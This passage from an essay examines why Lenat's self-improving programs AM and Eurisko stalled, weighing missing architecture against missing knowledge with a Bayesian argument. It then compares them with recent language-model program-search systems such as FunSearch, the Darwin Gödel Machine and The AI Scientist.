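One possible measure of the importance of the slots Eurisko invented is how many later heuristics relied on them. The surviving files might make it possible to count these. Lenat's printed entry for the slot IsA names its creator, "D. Lenat", and gives the time he created it, 12:01 on 4 April 1979. If the other slots have similar entries, researchers could separate Eurisko's slots from Lenat's and count the heuristics that refer to each.

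The failed edits to the control loop are also ambiguous, though they look like better evidence for missing architecture. Lenat attributed the bugs to a poor mastery of programming and of models of learning, which sounds like missing knowledge, so the same failure could also support the knowledge explanation.

### The case for missing knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that the programs had too little knowledge to learn much is stronger if a good vocabulary counts as knowledge. Lenat points out that "the size of ships is large" can mean at least six things, including that each ship is large, that there are many ships, and that data about ships take up a lot of memory. He gave each meaning its own slot in Eurisko. The winning Traveller fleets had many ships, most of them small, and nobody could state that finding in a notation that confused the size of a ship with the number of ships.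 Lenat's choice of slots therefore gave Eurisko some knowledge about fleets before it had simulated a battle.

The division into IfPotentiallyRelevant and IfTrulyRelevant also encodes the advice that a rule should make a quick check before a slow one. On this view, Lenat was supplying knowledge about what heuristics are made of when he broke them up. The representation explanation is then a special case of the knowledge explanation, and one would expect self-improvement to depend on many small additions rather than one big idea. Hanson similarly says that tools in general need "thousands of small insights" from a large community.

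Splitting Eurisko's heuristics into slots was a single idea, but working out which slots to have took years and many small corrections, some of them made by Eurisko itself.

Lenat tested the knowledge explanation on his own timetable, and that test poses a serious difficulty for it. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he wrote that Cyc had started in September 1984 and that the "crossover" to automated learning was due ten years later. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title was 1 September 1994. Lenat (1995) describes the hand-coded knowledge as a "critical mass" that would let Cyc gather more through language understanding and machine learning from the mid-1990s. He also writes that he and Mary Shepherd began in 1984 knowing they had little chance of success.

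Cyc's predicted takeoff did not happen, which counts against the idea that a large stock of hand-written facts would set off rapid learning. In 2008 Hanson, who admired the project, thought Cyc still had only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. The implications for Eurisko are less clear. According to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, Lenat started Cyc to supply Eurisko with general knowledge. But the plan he described in 1995 was for Cyc to learn by reading, not for Eurisko to resume its search using Cyc's facts.

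Yudkowsky objected that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it can still do. A chess program would play as well as before. He thought Cyc would be left with a little logic and perhaps the ability to count. He added that people can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that conversation is a useful ability too, and that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random symbol would destroy it.

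Neither man applied the test to AM or Eurisko, but both programs would do well on it. If someone consistently replaced every name in AM with a random symbol, the program would still loosen Equal, build bags of Ts and collect the numbers with two divisors, because it doesn't depend on what the names mean. Eurisko would design the same fleets whatever names it used for armour and agility, since the simulator's rules would still connect them. The programs contained real knowledge by Yudkowsky's standard, but very little of it.

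Yudkowsky could accept that, to get past its stall, Eurisko needed far more knowledge of the kind it already had, connected to something it could run and check, and still deny that a list of everyday facts would have helped. Lenat and Feigenbaum's evidence does not rule out that view, since their best example, Dendral, relied on knowledge of chemistry, not everyday facts.

### The case for drawing no conclusion

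*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* describes the programs as impressive but points out that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had confirmed Lenat's results or seriously tried to. It asks whether Eurisko might be "a gigantic case of Clever Hans", after a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. In the comments, one reader thought a "mechanical turk" more likely, after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Another found it very hard to believe that Eurisko worked as advertised, given how Lenat responded to requests for the code.

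The comparison to the Turk implies deliberate fraud, which is unlikely because the source code and run logs found among Lenat's Stanford files show that Eurisko exists, runs, and edits its own rules. The comparison to Clever Hans implies no dishonesty and remains a real possibility, because the user took part in AM's runs and Lenat regularly culled Eurisko's fleet rules.

Yudkowsky's random names suggest a way to test whether AM's user steered it to its discoveries. Researchers could scramble every name in AM, print its numbers as strings of symbols, and have someone answer its questions without knowing what it is working on. That person could not steer it towards primes, even unconsciously. If AM still reached primes about as often as it does with an informed user, the Clever Hans explanation would fail for that discovery.

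Lenat gave several explanations for the programs' results, Dietterich pointed to a dense space of concepts, and Haase pointed to closure. Nobody has run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations. If we don't know why the programs succeeded, we can hardly say what they lacked when they stalled, let alone apply the answer to a different kind of machine.

The sceptics sometimes go too far. One commenter spent half an hour on Lenat's papers without finding a description of Eurisko's main loop, but the *EURISKO* paper does contain one. Another, who was reimplementing AM for a school project on chess, found the thesis largely sufficient. A third got a professor's old version of AM to compile in the logic programming language Prolog. He never did anything with it, though a version in another language could have tested how much AM owed to Lisp.

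Poor documentation also casts much less doubt on the stall than on the early successes. Eurisko shows that a program's access to its own rules is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion, and none of the doubts about the record weakens this modest conclusion. Yudkowsky draws it too, remarking that destroying the world turned out to be a little harder than that.

### How far a stall should move opinion

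Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, shows that a program's stall can do little to settle whether its architecture or its limited knowledge was the cause. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that someone starts at even odds between two hypotheses. On the architecture hypothesis, a program like Eurisko cannot keep improving without new ideas about how to organize it. On the knowledge hypothesis, it mainly needs to know much more. The architecture hypothesis gives a 0.95 chance of a stall. The knowledge hypothesis gives 0.90, because Eurisko knew so little that it would probably have stalled anyway. After seeing the stall, the probability of the architecture hypothesis is

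0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925, or about 51%.

The evidence has changed the probability by one percentage point. Suppose the person had instead expected a program with little knowledge to get quite far, so that a stall had only a 0.50 chance under the knowledge hypothesis. The same stall then raises the probability of the architecture hypothesis to 0.475 / 0.725, or about 66%. Lenat and Feigenbaum, who wrote that the lack of knowledge had doomed the programs, might put the chance of a stall under the knowledge hypothesis at 0.99, which would lower that probability to 49%.

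The evidence is even weaker when reports leave the cause of the stall unclear. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the program would have stopped anyway, perhaps because memory was full or Lenat had moved on. Each probability of a stall then moves halfway to 1, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.95 to 0.975, so the two are closer together.

| Chance of a stall if knowledge was the problem | Architecture hypothesis after the stall | The same, if the program had an even chance of stopping anyway |
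|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 57% |

How much the stall counts as evidence against self-improving AI depends on how far one expected a program that knew little to get. AM's quick progress from sets to prime numbers could justify high hopes, and Lenat had such hopes when he first applied AM's methods to heuristics. Later readers know that the programs stalled, so they are likely to say that they would never have expected much. They would then judge the stall about equally likely whether or not self-improving AI is possible, so it would count for almost nothing.

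More stalls would help only slowly. If a stall has a 0.95 chance under one hypothesis and a 0.90 chance under the other, it would take 41 independent stalls to raise the probability of the first from 50% to 90%. If the chances were 0.95 and 0.50, it would take four. AM and Eurisko are not even two independent cases, because the same person built both and they shared many heuristics.

An experiment would be far more informative if the two hypotheses predicted different results. Suppose researchers gave a stalled program much more knowledge without changing its organization, and its chance of making progress again was 0.6 if the knowledge hypothesis was true and 0.1 if the architecture hypothesis was true. If the program did make progress again, the probability of the architecture hypothesis would fall from 50% to about 14%. In Lenat's one reported attempt, adding a few heuristics to AM by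 hand slightly raised the share of good concepts, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

### Language models as the source of edits

Lenat and Brown tied AM's success to a search in which small syntactic changes usually made sense. In many recent systems, a trained language model makes the changes by taking a program and writing a modified one. *LabBook* (2026) describes several of these systems. FunSearch, which evolved some of the measures of interest for FERMAT, keeps its scored programs in separate populations and gives the model the best of them in the next round. AlphaEvolve extends this to a broad range of problems in mathematics and computer systems. EoH stores each heuristic both as a description in ordinary language and as code. AM's rules also existed in English and in Lisp, but AM could not use the English version. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest to Eurisko because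 it evolves the code of agents that themselves write code, and keeps an archive of the variants.

If Lenat and Brown were right, program length should matter much less for systems that edit code using a model trained on human programs. Blind edits like AM's work on two-line programs but almost never on page-long ones. A trained model has learned something about how the parts of a long program fit together, so its edits should make sense more often. This should hold even in fields with no special tie to Lisp or any other language, because the edits now suit the field as a result of training.

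*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares a language-model system with genetic programming, which changes and recombines expressions without a trained model and is the nearest modern relative of AM's edits. On twelve problems that required finding the equation behind a set of data, the new system recovered the correct form of more equations than the genetic programming methods or existing language-model systems did. The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the edits, however, because the model also designs and runs experiments on each candidate between evaluations.

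Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of the experiments by running an otherwise identical version with them switched off. On two heuristic-design tasks, with three different language models, the full version wrote better programs. It also reached the quality of the other versions with far fewer evaluations, at a similar cost. Lenat never published such a comparison. The result suggests that finding out why a candidate fails helps considerably, even when the candidates are sensible. Eurisko used an early and much simpler version of this idea when it wrote rules to explain who had won a simulated battle.

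The representation explanation also implies that a search with a fixed model will slow down, because what the model has learned limits the good changes it can propose. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes this pattern on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a program must turn one coloured grid into another. Small open models solved between 1% and 2.25% of the tasks in a single attempt, and a search using up to 6,000 attempts did much better. But the gains from search typically grow only with the logarithm of the computing used, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount, and the model's abilities set a ceiling. The paper reports getting past this limit by repeatedly improving the model.

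Eurisko could not do that last step well. Its heuristics played the role of the model, and it ran out of improvements to them. In the ARC result, improving the proposer raised the ceiling, but only on one set of puzzles with an outside check on every answer. We cannot tell from it how many rounds of improvement remain before the next ceiling.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and produces a paper, in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Its papers scored higher as they switched to newer language models. An automated reviewer gave the scores, and they found it about as consistent with conference decisions as human reviewers are with each other.

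Three of its papers went to blind review at a workshop of a 2025 conference, and one scored 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The researchers had also selected the most promising material at each stage, much as Lenat did with Eurisko's fleets, and they judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. They list underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the common failures. These results come from models available in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to the limits of later ones.

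Yamada and colleagues list Lenat's work as a forerunner of their own and credit it with finding mathematical proofs, although AM proved nothing. Their introduction does not develop the comparison further. One difference is that The AI Scientist does not improve its own model, which gets better only when a company trains a new one.

The success of language models cannot show whether Eurisko lacked knowledge or the right architecture, because they have more knowledge than Eurisko and a different architecture. They succeed after training on an enormous amount of text and code, which fits the knowledge explanation. Lenat predicted that a program would need a massive body of knowledge before it could learn well, but he expected people to write it down by hand. Language models instead learn it from examples, and supporters of the architectural explanation can argue that this method was the missing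 insight.

Systems such as FunSearch also have an easier task than AM in one respect, because an evaluator scores every candidate, as the simulator did for Eurisko's fleets. AM had to decide for itself which concepts were worth pursuing. The success of these newer systems suggests that a program can achieve a lot with good edits and a reliable test. It doesn't show whether a program that must also choose its own problems would keep making progress.

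A version of Yudkowsky's random-names test could show how far a model's good edits depend on familiar notation. Researchers could give a language model the same search problem in an ordinary programming language and in an invented one with the same structure but unfamiliar names, with each operation fully defined. If the share of useful edits stayed about the same, the model would have learned something general about how programs work. If it fell sharply, the model would have been relying on human notation, as AM relied on the bags that Lenat gave it, and its search would probably slow down wherever people had not yet worked out a good notation.
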